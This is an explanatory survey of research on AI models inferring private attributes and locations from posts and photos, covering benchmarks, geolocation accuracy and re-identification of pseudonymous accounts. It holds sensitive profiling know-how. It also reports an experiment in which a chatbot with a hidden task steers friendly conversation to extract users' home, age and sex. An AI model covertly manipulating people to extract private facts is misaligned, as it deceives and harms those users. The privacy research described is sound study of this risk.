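# How AI models infer private attributes and locations from text and photos

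## What does it mean for an AI model to infer something private?

Attribute inference means working out a fact about a person, such as age, income, occupation or home city, from text or images that do not state it. People have always done this, and general-purpose AI models can now do it too, including large language models, which read and write text, and vision-language models, which also accept images. Researchers treat attribute inference as a privacy problem because the person who wrote the text or posted the photo never chose to share the fact.

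*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives an example based on Reddit, a forum site where most people use pseudonyms. In an invented comment, a user complains about a nasty intersection on their commute: "I always get stuck there waiting for a hook turn." The researchers kept the comment close to real posts but made it up to avoid publishing anyone's own words. When they gave it to GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, it answered that the writer came from Melbourne.

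The clue is "hook turn", a manoeuvre in which a driver crosses the other lanes from the outer edge of the road instead of waiting in the middle. The inference also relies on knowing that few places ask motorists to turn this way, and that central Melbourne does, to keep its tram tracks clear. The word "commute" makes it unlikely that the writer is a tourist. Together, these make Melbourne a very good guess, but not a certain one. Cyclists in Denmark and scooter riders in Taiwan also make hook turns, and the writer doesn't mention a vehicle. Even someone who drives to work in Melbourne might live an hour outside the city.

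GPT-4 gave the sensible reason that Melbourne in particular uses hook turns, but the reason a model states may have little to do with how it reached a correct guess. *GeoRC* (Talreja, Diao and colleagues, 2026) compared models' explanations of where a photo was taken with those of three top players of GeoGuessr, a game of locating street scenes. The models tended to pick a place first and then justify it. Explanations from small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, scored only slightly higher than explanations that a language model made up from the place's name without seeing the photo.

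### Memorization, metadata and faces

Most early research on privacy in language models concerned memorization, a model's reproduction of data it saw in training. Memorization can expose only people whose data was in the training set, but a model can infer private information from whatever someone gives it after training, including a comment posted the same day.

Inference and recall can be hard to tell apart in a test that uses old public posts, so Staab and colleagues checked for recall. They took the 720 comments in their Reddit test set that were long enough, gave several models the first part of each, and compared the models' continuations with what the users had written. The close matches included two well-known jokes, thirteen addresses of known websites, a calculation, a paragraph of law and a meme, which probably all appear in many places online. Word-for-word recall is therefore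 a poor explanation for the models' success. The check would not detect less exact recall, such as a faint association between a prolific poster and a city, and the team could not run it on Anthropic's Claude models.

Older security papers use "attribute inference attack" in a narrower sense. The attacker already has part of a record from a model's training data, such as a hospital entry with the patient's ethnicity missing, and queries the model to fill the gap. Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, found that existing attacks of this kind revealed little that an attacker could not have learned from general statistics without the model. Inference from posts and photos does not require the person to appear in the training data.

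Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, sort these cases by the model's role. The model serves as a data store in memorization and as an inference engine in attribute inference. It can also serve as a search engine, when a model with web access finds a fact that someone has already stated, such as the name of a pet. They counted 1,322 papers on AI privacy from leading conferences between 2016 and 2025. Of these, 48.4% dealt with leakage of training data, a category in which they include the older kind of attribute inference attack. Only 5.8% dealt with inference from new material.

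Phones and cameras often write GPS coordinates into a photo's metadata, which anyone who opens the file with suitable software can read. Reading a location this way is lookup rather than inference. Deleting the metadata prevents lookup but leaves the shop signs, road markings and plants in the picture, which a model uses to infer the location.

Face recognition is different again, since it matches a face to a known person. A related field, human attribute recognition, classifies the people in a picture by sex, age or clothing. Both require a person in the picture. *Private Attribute Inference from Images with Vision-Language Models* (Tömekçe, Vero and colleagues, 2024) therefore concentrates on images where the clues are in something other than a person. One example is a dormitory room with a football team's logo on the wall. GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, recognized the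 logo of the Green Bay Packers and suggested that the occupant was from Wisconsin. The reasoning is similar to that in the hook-turn case, but the clue is weaker, because many Packers fans have never lived in Wisconsin.

### Who infers what, and from what

In security research, a "threat model" describes who might do harm and with what means. Staab and colleagues set out a simple one for text. An attacker has a collection of other people's writing, perhaps copied from a public forum or taken from leaked chat logs. The attacker adds a fixed set of instructions to each person's posts and sends the result to an off-the-shelf model, which returns guesses about attributes such as location (Melbourne), age (47) and sex (female). Tömekçe and colleagues apply the same approach to photos. They assume only that the attacker can send queries and read the answers, as any customer can. The attacker doesn't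 have to train a model or collect training examples.

The holder of the text need not be hostile, either. *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studied AI assistants that write messages on a user's behalf and can draw on stored information about that user. In one example, an assistant books a hotel for someone with diabetes. It never mentions the illness, but it asks for a refrigerator for medical supplies and a low-sugar breakfast, so the travel coordinator can infer the diabetes. The coordinator already knows who the traveller is and learns a new fact about them, whereas someone collecting facts from a pseudonymous forum account may not know whose they are.

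### What came before, and what changed

Researchers have long studied how to guess people's traits from their writing, a problem called author profiling. *SPARC* (Tsaprazlis, Yi and colleagues, 2026) traces the early work to classifiers for age and gender, such as those built for PAN, a yearly text forensics competition. Entrants built a system for a specific trait and trained it on texts by people whose traits they knew.

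Image geolocation, estimating where a photo was taken, followed a similar course. In *IM2GPS*, Hays and Efros (2008) used a collection of more than six million photos with GPS tags. Their program compared a new photo's colours, textures and lines with those of the stored photos, and estimated its location from where the most similar ones were taken. It did not read signs or identify plants. Later systems replaced these comparisons with neural networks, but were still built only for geolocation.

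General models do both jobs, and many others, without special training. Staab and colleagues had GPT-4 predict whether the authors of tweets from the 2018 PAN contest were male or female. It was right for 90.2% of authors, while the best specialized entry in the contest, trained on 3,000 labelled profiles, had reached 82.2%. The comparison is rough because the samples of authors differed, but the 8-point gap is much larger than the spread among the contest's leading entries, which were within 1.2 points of each other. For photos, Talreja and colleagues judge that general vision-language models roughly match purpose-built geolocation systems.

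The larger change is that inference now takes far less money and time. A patient investigator could always have read someone's posts and noticed the hook turn, but few people were worth the hours. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, call this protection "practical obscurity" and argue that it no longer holds, because models pick up on the same signals as a skilled investigator, far more cheaply. Staab and colleagues estimate that models make profiling from text about 100 times cheaper and 240 times faster. For images, Tömekçe and colleagues estimate about 117 times cheaper and 480 times faster. The time figure for text compares one person labelling profiles by hand with one person running a script that can process several profiles at once, so it partly measures parallel work. That comparison seems fair here, because someone profiling a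 whole forum would also process profiles in parallel.

### How harmless traits identify people

A home city or an age band is true of many thousands of people. Combinations are another matter. The classic result comes from Sweeney (2000), in *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, who used the 1990 US census to estimate how many Americans had a combination of traits that nobody else shared. The answer depends heavily on which traits go in:

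- Five-digit ZIP code, gender and full date of birth probably singled out 87% of the population.
- With the city or town in place of the ZIP code, the share was 53%.
- With only the county, it was 18%.

Sweeney bought the voter list for Cambridge, Massachusetts, for twenty dollars. Two genders, five ZIP codes and 100 years of birth dates make 365,000 possible combinations. The city had only 54,805 voters, so most were bound to share their combination with few others or none. The list also gave names, so anyone could match it with hospital records that omitted names but kept the other three fields.

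People often quote the 87% figure without its conditions, and it may be too high. Golle (2006), in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, repeated the calculation and got 61% for 1990 and 63% for 2000. He could not explain the gap because he lacked the details of Sweeney's method. Nearly all the identifying power comes from the full date of birth. When Golle kept the ZIP code and gender but used only the year of birth, the share of people with a unique combination fell to 0.2%, and the typical person under 50 was in a group of about 200 people with the same combination. Models that read posts usually infer something like "early thirties, Melbourne", which is too coarse for either the 87% or the 63% to apply.

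Even a coarse profile greatly reduces the number of people it could describe. The table below uses invented round numbers to illustrate a search for one woman, an accountant in a city of half a million.

| Inferred trait | Share of those left who fit | People left |
|---|---|---|
| Lives in the city | – | 500,000 |
| Female | 50% | 250,000 |
| Aged 30 to 34 | 8% | 20,000 |
| Accountant | 1% | 200 |

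If 200 people fit a profile, one more clue that fits one in fifty of them, perhaps a mention of growing up in Portugal, leaves four. An ordinary web search might then find the right person. This last step is called re-identification, which means linking a pseudonymous account to a named person or to another account of the same person. It is separate from inference, which supplies the profile that a person or program then has to match.

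Now suppose the accountant is really 36. She drops out at the third row, and no later clue can bring her back. The final list still has 200 people on it and looks just as convincing, but all of them are the wrong people. If the guesses for city, sex, age and occupation are each right 90% of the time, and the errors are independent, all four are right only about 66% of the time. At 80% each, the figure is 41%. A searcher can allow for an error in age by widening the band to 30–39, which keeps the accountant in but roughly doubles the list.

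### How to read the scores

Studies of attribute inference mostly report accuracy. Top-1 accuracy is how often a model's first guess is right, and top-3 accuracy is how often the right answer is among its first three. If a model answers "Sydney, Melbourne, Brisbane" for the hook-turn commuter, who lives in Melbourne, it is correct only by the top-3 measure. Top-3 accuracy suits a question with hundreds of possible answers, such as a home city, but it is worthless for a trait with only two or three recorded values, since three guesses cover them all.

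Neither number means much unless we know how often a program would be right by always guessing the most common answer. If 80% of the people in a test are men, a program that always answers "male" scores 80%. Jayaraman and Evans compared three attacks of the older kind with a rule that always named the most common value, and the rule did better in three of four settings. On race in US census data, the rule was right 78% of the time, while none of the attacks got above 65%.

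Huang and colleagues test whether an assistant's messages let a recipient infer a user's sensitive attribute. A language model simulating the recipient reads the assistant's message and guesses the attribute. They then repeat the test with an assistant that never had the sensitive records, and subtract the correct guesses that occur anyway. When told to protect privacy, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol never named the attribute outright. After this subtraction, the recipient still guessed it from at least one of five replies in 21.0% of cases on its first guess, and in 25.2% within three guesses.

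Some tests use yes-or-no questions, which make the chance level easy to state. Tsaprazlis and colleagues gave models transcripts of podcasts and asked whether two speakers had the same sex, age group or accent. The models beat chance on sex and accent but were close to chance on age. The age result may be due as much to the test as to the speech, because software assigned the age labels from the recordings, and human listeners agreed with those labels only 64% of the time.

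Re-identification needs other measures because a searcher can decline to guess. Precision is the share of guesses that are correct, and recall is the share of all targets correctly identified. Lermen and colleagues gave an AI agent with web search the profiles of 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, after removing names and other direct identifiers. The agent identified 226 of them correctly and 25 incorrectly, and mostly abstained on the rest. Its precision was 90% (226 of 251 guesses) and its recall was 67% (226 of 338 targets). These users had all publicly linked their real identities to their accounts, so they were probably easier to find than people who try to hide.

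The baseline for such a search is the success rate of random guessing, which depends on the number of candidates. If one candidate is right, a random guess succeeds half the time with two candidates and once in 10,000 tries with 10,000. If most targets are not among the candidates at all, a searcher who always names someone will usually name the wrong person, and a test in which every target had a match will greatly overstate the search's precision.

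For locations, studies often give the median error distance, which is the distance in kilometres that half of the guesses fall within. If five guesses miss by 2, 10, 40, 900 and 8,000 kilometres, the median is 40, even though two of them miss by at least 900. The average is about 1,790 kilometres, mostly because of the worst guess. Many studies therefore also report how many guesses land within a fixed radius. According to Carnegie Mellon's *Was this Photo Taken?*, a news item about the 2008 system, the program placed 16% of more than 200 test photos within 200 kilometres, which was up to 30 times better than chance. Such comparisons depend on how chance is defined. Photos cluster where people live and travel, so always guessing a much-photographed city will beat picking random points on the globe, even though neither method looks at the photos.

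## How accurately do models infer age, income and other traits from text and photos?

Staab and colleagues ran the founding test on real posts, and later studies have largely copied its design. They sampled 520 Reddit profiles, with 5,814 comments from 2012 to early 2016, and looked for eight attributes: age, sex, education, occupation, income, relationship status, home location and place of birth. Two of the researchers read the profiles and recorded every attribute they could infer, rating from 1 to 5 how certain they were and how hard the inference was. They could see which forum each comment came from and use a search engine for the hardest cases, while the models saw only the comments and their dates.

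The labellers produced 1,184 labels, and the team scored the models on the 1,066 that the labellers were at least "quite certain" about. GPT-4's first guess matched the label 85.5% of the time, and one of its first three matched 95.2% of the time. Larger models did better; Meta's open-weight Llama 2 scored 51% with 7 billion parameters and 66% with 70 billion. The labelling took 112 hours of work, worth about $2,250 at the wage the team assumed, while GPT-4 took 27.5 minutes and cost about $20.

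About a quarter of the labels are at hardness 1, where the writer practically states the fact, for instance by mentioning a finished master's degree. At hardness 4, the labeller usually had to look something up. In one example, which the team invented but modelled on real posts, a writer in Switzerland mentions having to do "RS" before university. RS is the army's recruit school, which is compulsory only for men, so the writer is probably male. GPT-4 did better at hardness 4 than at hardness 3, probably because it had learned many of the facts in training that the labellers had to look up.

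### What the 85.5% covers

Eight attributes for each of 520 people make 4,160 possible labels. The labellers were confident about only 1,066, roughly two per person. GPT-4 matched 85.5% of those labels, or about 911, which is 22% of the 4,160.

| Attribute | Scored labels | GPT-4's accuracy on them | Correct answers as a share of all 520 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 279 | 97.8% | 53% |
| Place of birth | 41 | 92.7% | 7% |
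| Relationship status | 165 | 91.5% | 29% |
| Location | 232 | 86.2% | 38% |
| Age | 120 | 78.3% | 18% |
| Occupation | 74 | 71.6% | 10% |
| Education | 115 | 67.8% | 15% |
| Income | 40 | 62.5% | 5% |
| All | 1,066 | 85.5% | 22% |

GPT-4 wasn't scored on the other 3,094 facts. It might have got many of them right, so 22% is only the share that the test shows it got right, and its accuracy across everyone could be higher. The missing scores matter to anyone who uses such a profile, because a model can name an income bracket for someone who never hinted at money, and that guess looks just like guesses based on evidence. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) calls this over-inference and tests 12 models for it, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

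Staab and colleagues took comments only from 381 forums likely to contain personal clues, such as those for particular cities, so a random set of comments would probably reveal less. But they also capped each profile at about four and a half pages of text, and many people have written far more.

### Are the labels right?

The labels are careful human judgments, not facts that the users reported about themselves. Two labellers both worked on about a quarter of the data, agreeing on 222 of 246 labels and strongly disagreeing on only seven. GPT-4 matched 92.7% of the labels they agreed on, so some of its apparent mistakes may be due to doubtful labels. But agreement is limited evidence of accuracy, because people and models can share a stereotype. If a man writes about make-up and both the labeller and the model judge him to be a woman, the test counts the model's answer as correct.

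A synthetic benchmark gives some idea of how often such labels are wrong. In *A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference*, Yukhymenko, Staab and colleagues (2024) invented 300 people and had GPT-4 write forum comments in their names. Human labels matched the invented attributes 83% of the time. The error rate on the real Reddit profiles may be lower, since that dataset excludes the least certain labels, but an error rate near 17% would make a score of 85.5% hard to interpret.

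The synthetic benchmark SynthPAI still has the selection problem. It includes only labels that matched the truth, so it tests models on attributes that a person had already inferred correctly. The simulated writers were also told to make their comments strongly reflect their profiles without stating the attributes outright. GPT-4 scored 76%, the best of 18 models.

*GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence. Besides SynthPAI, the study used the real comment histories of 208 Reddit users who displayed their age and sex in "flair", a short tag next to a username. The researchers removed comments flagged as stating either fact directly. With a plain prompt, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, still got 92.1% of the answers right. This result avoids both main objections to the earlier study, since the labels come from the users themselves and exist whether or not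 a human reader could have guessed them. However, it covers only two attributes, and the users averaged about 450 comments each. The scoring for age was also generous, since a range counted as correct if it contained the true age.

### How much better than guessing?

GPT-4 scored 90.2% at inferring sex from tweets by equal numbers of men and women, where always giving the same answer would have scored 50%. The tweet set also had a label for every author, whereas the Reddit test may have left out the people whose sex was hardest to infer. That could explain why GPT-4 scored higher on Reddit (97.8%), although the texts also differ.

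*Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) reports that always guessing the median age, as a baseline, comes within five years for 24.0% of authors in the SynthPAI benchmark. GPT-4's accuracy on age in the same benchmark was 69.4%, though only on authors with an age label. The 2026 paper also tests whether age leaks from the running numerical summary that some language models keep of the text they are reading. A program that saw a small sample of those numbers, and none of the text, came within five years for 47.7% of authors.

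Accuracy on income is much less certain. GPT-4 got 25 of 40 labels right, and with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 47% to 76%. There were five income brackets, and if half of the labelled people were in the same one, always guessing that bracket would have scored 50%, which is within that range.

### Newer models and methods

More elaborate methods have added little to accuracy on text. Khan and colleagues tested three methods on SynthPAI, all using GPT-4o. A plain prompt scored 88.7%, a team of AI agents from *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025) scored 88.3%, and the researchers' own system, which links each guess to the posts behind it, scored 86.7%. These scores are higher than GPT-4's 76%, but part of the increase may come from looser scoring, which counted an answer as correct if it named the right country when asked for a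 person's city.

The linking system is more useful for showing which posts contain the clues. On the real Reddit histories, it typically traced a guess to about 3% of a user's posts. When the researchers deleted those posts for a set of correct guesses and reran the system, it still got 73.3% of them right, compared with 88.3% when they deleted the same number of random posts. This suggests that a few posts matter more than the rest, but that people often reveal the same fact in several posts.

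*Evaluating Personal Information Output from Conversational Interactions in Generative AI Systems* (2026) graded what OpenAI's GPT-5.2, one of the more recent models tested on text, inferred about users from their conversations. It gave high grades to 90% of the model's answers on languages used, 66.66% of those on current residence and 45.45% of those on family composition. Judging by these percentages, there were probably only about ten cases per attribute, so the ranking is more informative than the exact values.

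All these tests use text that people had already written, but a chatbot can also ask questions. Staab and colleagues gave a GPT-4 chatbot a friendly public role and the hidden task of finding out the user's home, age and sex. To avoid deceiving real people, they had GPT-4 play the users as well and told it not to reveal those facts. Over 224 conversations, the chatbot's guesses were right 59.2% of the time (60.3% for location, 49.6% for age and 67.9% for sex). Each figure is 26 to 30 points below GPT-4's result on real posts, though the team describes the results as similar, and the figure for sex is not far above the 50% expected from random guessing. The team also told the simulated users to give specific answers that strongly reflected their profiles. The experiment shows that a model can steer a conversation towards private facts, but gives little idea of how often this would work on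 real people.

### Photos

Tömekçe and colleagues applied the same design to photos. They collected pictures from Reddit forums about subjects such as desks, living rooms, gardens and cats, and labelled them using only the picture and web searches. They then read each poster's last 100 comments and dropped any label that the comments contradicted. This catches some mistakes, but not wrong labels about things the poster never mentioned. Of the 554 remaining labels, 500 came from pictures that showed no part of a person.

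GPT-4V got 77.6% of the labels right. The best open-weight model, CogAgent-VQA, got 66.4%, ahead of Google's Gemini-Pro at 60.8%. GPT-4V got 88.9% of the labels right for pictures that showed part of a person and 76.4% for the other pictures. Much of that gap may come from the mix of traits, since most labels in the first group were for sex or age. GPT-4V processed the whole set in five minutes for $12, while the human labellers took 40 hours and cost $1,400.

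As with text, GPT-4V did best on sex (94.5%) and worst on income (46.3%). CogAgent-VQA reached 50.0% on income, again with five brackets, so neither model clearly did better than always naming the most common bracket. Gemini-Pro scored only 52.3% on sex. It often answered, sensibly, that it couldn't tell without a person in the picture, and the test counts that answer as a failure.

The location scores need the most care to interpret. GPT-4V scored 87.0% on where the poster lived, but a guess counted as correct even if only the country was right. The scoring instructions treat New York as a less precise match for Los Angeles, not as an error. Reddit has so many American users that always answering "United States" would probably score well. When the team required the right city or state wherever the label gave one, the score fell to 58.4%. The score for where the picture was taken fell from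 79.3% to 34.8%. Applying the stricter rule to both attributes would remove 63 correct answers and lower GPT-4V's overall score from 77.6% to about 66%.

Small details, such as the print on a letter in the background, can be too blurred for a model to read. The team therefore let GPT-4V choose three areas of a picture for a program to enlarge. This raised the strict score by 6.5 points for home location and by 4.3 points for where the picture was taken. It did not change how often the model got the home country right, which suggests that zooming mainly helps the model narrow down a place it has already roughly identified.

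### Collections of photos

A phone's photo album contains far more clues than one picture. In *The Eye of Sherlock Holmes*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recruited 251 volunteers from 31 occupations, who each supplied ten photos and reported 12 facts about themselves, including age, income, health and personality type. The researchers' system, HolmesEye, uses a vision-language model to describe the photos individually and in groups of three. A language model then combines the descriptions, generates follow-up questions about missing details and produces the final answers.

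HolmesEye averaged 90.5 points out of 100 when it used Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet for both jobs, compared with 79.7 for the same model with a single well-written prompt. Fifty people who tried the task on a sample of the volunteers averaged 75.5 and took about eleven and a half minutes per volunteer, compared with three and a half for HolmesEye. With the single prompt, Claude's score rose from 62.2 with five photos to 79.7 with ten, but an eleventh photo added only 0.4 points.

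These scores are not comparable with GPT-4V's 77.6%, because Liu and colleagues gave partial credit. A near miss on income lost only some of the marks, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet itself graded the answers on age, region, occupation and personality type. Personality types have four letters with two options each, so a random guess gets two letters right on average and might earn half marks, which makes HolmesEye's 70.2 for personality type less impressive than it sounds.

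The volunteers' own labels are better than human guesses. However, the researchers had asked for photos that subtly reflected the volunteers' attributes, and an ordinary album would be less revealing. Some volunteers supplied similar public pictures instead of their own. The models also consistently placed too many people in higher social and economic classes, an error that adding more photos would not necessarily correct.

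*Auditing M-LLMs for Privacy Risks* (2025) combined text and images in more than 500 synthetic profiles and also found that models did better than people. A Qwen model and GPT-4o did the grading, which may have favoured Qwen and GPT-4o, two of the six models tested.

### From a profile to a person

Someone who has a profile of a person can try to match it to a name. Lermen and colleagues tested an AI agent that did this for Hacker News users. It correctly identified 67% of them, and 90% of the identifications it made were correct. It cost between $1 and $4 per person. These users had made their identities public, so they had little reason to hold back details such as employers, universities and interests, which the researchers left in the profiles.

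Lermen and colleagues also ran a smaller test on people who had expected some privacy. Anthropic had published partly redacted interviews with 125 scientists about their use of AI, and the team ran its agent on the 33 who discussed their past research. The agent named 11 people, and the team judged nine of the names correct, though it couldn't be certain. That is 27% of the 33, well below the 67% for Hacker News.

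Lermen and colleagues also ran larger tests with a fixed sequence of steps. A model summarizes each account, a search program shortlists accounts with similar summaries, and another model picks the best match and rates its confidence. Accepting only the most confident matches makes a larger share of them correct but misses more true matches. When the cutoff was set so that 99% of accepted matches were correct, this method linked 45.1% of 987 LinkedIn profiles to the right account among about 89,000 on Hacker News. An older method that compares lists of traits linked 0.1%.

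Recall at the same precision was only 2.8% on a harder task. The researchers took 9,781 Reddit users who discussed films and separated each person's posts in the main film forum from their posts in smaller ones. They then tried to match the two sets using only the opinions about films. Nearly half of the users had mentioned just one film in both places. At 90% precision, recall was 3.1% for those users but 48.1% for people with ten or more films in common. So how easily a person can be found depends heavily on how much they repeat across accounts.

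In both tasks, every target had a match somewhere in the pool, which is unlikely in real life. Lermen and colleagues argue that a careful searcher should make no more wrong guesses on ordinary accounts than on the test accounts. Even if they are right, precision can fall sharply. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a searcher finds the right match for 50% of the people who have one, picks a wrong match for 2% of them, and names someone for 3% of the people who have no match.

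| People with a match, out of 1,000 | Right names | Wrong names | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 500 | 20 | 96% |
| 100 | 50 | 29 | 63% |
| 10 | 5 | 30 | 14% |

The searcher can respond by accepting only the best matches. In a third test, Lermen and colleagues split Reddit users' comments into an earlier and a later period. They estimated that if only one target in 10,000 had a match, a search strict enough for 90% of its accepted matches to be correct would still find about 9% of the true matches.

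Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) tests a related skill, recognizing that accounts on different platforms belong to one person. The company generated 200 tasks from fictional protest movements in Mexico City and Kolkata, with simulated posts on WhatsApp, Telegram, Instagram and Facebook. Models had to link the accounts and sort their owners by relevance to an investigation. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did best at both. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, linked accounts about as well as the leading models on the easy and medium tasks but fell behind on the hard ones, where the simulated people took more care to hide.

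Anthropic uses the results to compare models, not to estimate how well they would do on real accounts, because the simulated posts contain repetitive and unnatural phrasing. The speed figures depend less on how realistic the posts are. A typical task contains about 37,000 words. An analyst would need two and a half hours just to read it, while Mythos Preview finished its assessment in about 11 minutes.

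## How precisely can models tell where a photo was taken or where a writer lives?

People who are good at placing photos usually start with a large area and narrow it down by combining clues. In Georgia Tech's *Researchers Use GeoGuessr Champion to Test Geolocation Accuracy in VLMs*, Radu Casapu, the 2025 GeoGuessr world champion, explains how he placed a photo of a road. A distant house with white walls and a red hipped roof suggested Spain or Portugal. Trees that looked like eucalyptus pointed to northern Portugal or to Galicia in north-western Spain. The signposts were flat and wide, a type common in Spain but not in Portugal, so he correctly chose Galicia.

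Talreja and colleagues collected 800 explanations like this from Casapu and two other top players. The players most often cited infrastructure, such as utility poles and bollards, followed by plants and buildings. They also used clues that ordinary photos don't contain, such as the look of Google's Street View car.

In *Doxing via the Lens*, Luo, Lu and colleagues (2025) sorted the clues that three models gave when they placed a photo in the right metropolitan area. Common clues included buildings, plants, light, street signs, number plates and rubbish bins. But models can treat a clue as more specific to one place than it is. In one example from Talreja and colleagues, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took a white roadside post with an orange reflector as proof that a photo was taken in Germany, but the road was in the Czech Republic.

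In an example from Anthropic, its Mythos 5 model correctly placed a pub called the "Stags Head" in Cape Town, South Africa, by combining the name with other clues in the photo. Two other Anthropic models, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, matched the name to a more famous Stags Head in New Zealand. Sonnet 5 answered Wellington, while Opus 5's reasoning became muddled and it answered Melbourne, Australia. Both answers are more than 10,000 km off. A seemingly precise clue such as a pub's name misleads a model that associates it with only one of the pubs that share it.

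### How close the guesses land

The pub photo illustrates a larger test that Anthropic published in September 2026. The company gave models 6,000 photos from Flickr, a photo-sharing site, and hid the location tags. It balanced the photos across continents and removed those that nobody could place, such as extreme close-ups. The models couldn't search the web or use any other tools.

| Model | Median error | Guesses within 1 km |
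|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 37.0 km | 23.7% |
| Mythos 5 | 47.2 km | 23.1% |
| Opus 5 | 181 km | 18.0% |
| Sonnet 5 | 384 km | 9.9% |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 385 km | 16.7% |

Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3 have almost the same median error, but Kimi K3 placed about 1,000 of the photos within a kilometre and Sonnet 5 only about 590. For someone worried about being found, the share of photos placed within a kilometre is more useful than the median. The gap between Mythos Preview and Opus 5 also looks smaller by that measure. Mythos Preview's median error is about a fifth of Opus 5's, but it placed only about a third more photos within a kilometre.

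The Flickr collection has long been public, so the models may have seen some of the photos in training. Anthropic repeated the test with photos from after the models' knowledge cutoff and got a similar distribution of results, which makes memorization an unlikely explanation. Tools might improve the results somewhat. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) found in *GEO-Detective* that image search and other aids added a few points to the accuracy of OpenAI's o3.

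Some of this accuracy was already possible in 2023. In *PIGEON*, Haas, Skreta and colleagues (2023) trained a specialized system on about 4.5 million photos from Flickr and Wikipedia. On one set of Flickr photos, the system had a median error of 383 km and placed 10.4% within a kilometre, nearly the same as Sonnet 5. Its test was probably harder, because the Flickr photos included some that were impossible to locate, such as a picture of a water bottle. The Mythos models are clearly more accurate than that system, even though they were not built for geolocation.

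### Are models better than the best players?

Anthropic concludes that the best models are "approaching superhuman capabilities for geolocating outdoor photos". It had no human results for its Flickr photos, so it compared the models with GeoGuessr players, using errors that Haas and colleagues recorded in 458 matches. The median error was 151 km for the Champion Division (the top 0.01% of players), 174 km for the Master Division and 1,714 km for the Gold Division. Only the two Mythos models beat the Champion Division's median.

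Some differences between the tasks make GeoGuessr easier, and others make it harder. Players can turn and move around in Street View, so they see more than a single photo shows. But the locations get harder with every round of a match. Haas and colleagues' own Street View system had a median error of 44 km on a random set of locations and did worse in the matches for this reason, so the champions might also have missed by much less than 151 km on an easier set. Street View also includes many empty roads, while people take Flickr photos in places they choose to visit.

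Talreja and colleagues compared people and models on Street View scenes from the same collection. Their three experts named the right country 97.3%, 96.7% and 90.0% of the time, while the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 91.2%. Small differences are hard to interpret because, judging by the percentages, the experts' scores seem to cover the 150 scenes that all three examined and the models' scores all 500. The experts also sometimes used the game's compass, which the models didn't have.

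The gap was wider for explanations of the guesses. The researchers scored each explanation out of 100 by how well it agreed with an expert's. Experts' explanations averaged about 57 when compared with each other, and those of the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, scored about 44. Models often missed small details that experts noticed, such as distant snow poles or the striped ends of a bridge. The study dates from January 2026 and doesn't include any of the models in Anthropic's test.

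A more recent comparison uses GeoGuessr's scoring system, which gives up to 5,000 points per guess. Haas and colleagues worked out the approximate formula from game results:

score = 5000 × e^(−d / 1492.7)

Here d is the size of the miss in kilometres. The formula gives these scores:

| Miss | Score |
|---|---|
| 500 m | 4,998 |
| 5 km | 4,983 |
| 200 km | 4,373 |

The scoring system works well for a game that covers the whole world, but it is almost no help in judging whether a model has found an address. A guess that is 500 metres off may leave only a few streets to check, while one that is 5 km off may be in the wrong town, yet their scores differ by only 15 points. Even a guess 200 km away, which in Europe could easily be in another country, earns 87% of the maximum score.

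*GeoGuesser Bench* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used almost the same formula to test 23 models on 42 rounds from the finals of the GeoGuessr world championship. The models could turn, zoom and move through the scenes. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, averaged 4,352 points, compared with 4,770 for the human finalists. The human score uses the better of two players' guesses in each round, so it is higher than a single finalist would average. The players had only a minute per round, but they could place their guesses on a map and the models couldn't.

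Many of the models' low scores come from not answering. Claude Fable 5, another Anthropic model, averaged 2,821 points because it scored zero in 18 of the 42 rounds, usually after running out of its 40 allowed steps. In the other 24 rounds it averaged 4,937, above the human figure, though those may have been the easier rounds. Opus 4.8's score rose to 4,646 points when the researchers stopped it from moving around. These results suggest that the best models recognize places about as well as the finalists do but use their allowed steps poorly. The test did not include Opus 5 or either Mythos model.

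Mao and colleagues also asked models to name the place they were in. The five strongest got the country right 82% to 89% of the time, but the street only 27% to 45% of the time. There were only 11 street questions, so 27% to 45% is three to five correct answers.

Investigators care about exact locations. Bellingcat, which verifies photos and videos for its investigations, responded to Anthropic's claim with its own test in October 2026. In *Can LLMs Supercharge Geolocations?*, Postma and Ramalho (2026) gave each model 52 photos that had never appeared online and asked for one set of coordinates for each. Besides the GeoGuessr score, they used a logarithmic score, in which cutting the error from 5 km to 500 metres counts as much as cutting it from 500 km to 50 km. Anthropic's Opus and Fable models and Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best. The top models placed over half of the photos within 25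 km, and several placed at least 10 of the 52 within 1 km.

Postma and Ramalho emphasize that no model came close to perfect at finding the exact spot, and that trustworthy work still needs people. Their numbers are similar to Anthropic's, however. They report 10 hits in 52 photos, or 19%, though with so few photos the true rate could be anywhere from about 11% to 32%. Anthropic's top three models placed 18% to 24% of photos within a kilometre. The two groups mainly disagree about what counts as success. A model that gets within 25 km half the time may well beat nearly everyone at a guessing game, but an investigator who published its answers unchecked would often be wrong.

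Even so, models have improved quickly. In Bellingcat's August 2025 round of tests, Google's AI Mode was the only model to identify the Dutch town of Noordwijk in one of the photos. It is still unclear whether the best models now beat the best people, because none of these tests gave the Mythos models and top players the same photos.

### Homes and private settings

Most of these tests use photos of public places, but people mostly worry about someone finding their home. Luo and colleagues therefore took 500 photos with iPhones in six parts of California. More than 100 were staged scenes in which the researchers posed for selfies and other pictures. They asked 13 models from 2024 and 2025 for an address, and gave the same task to 268 people with little or no geolocation experience.

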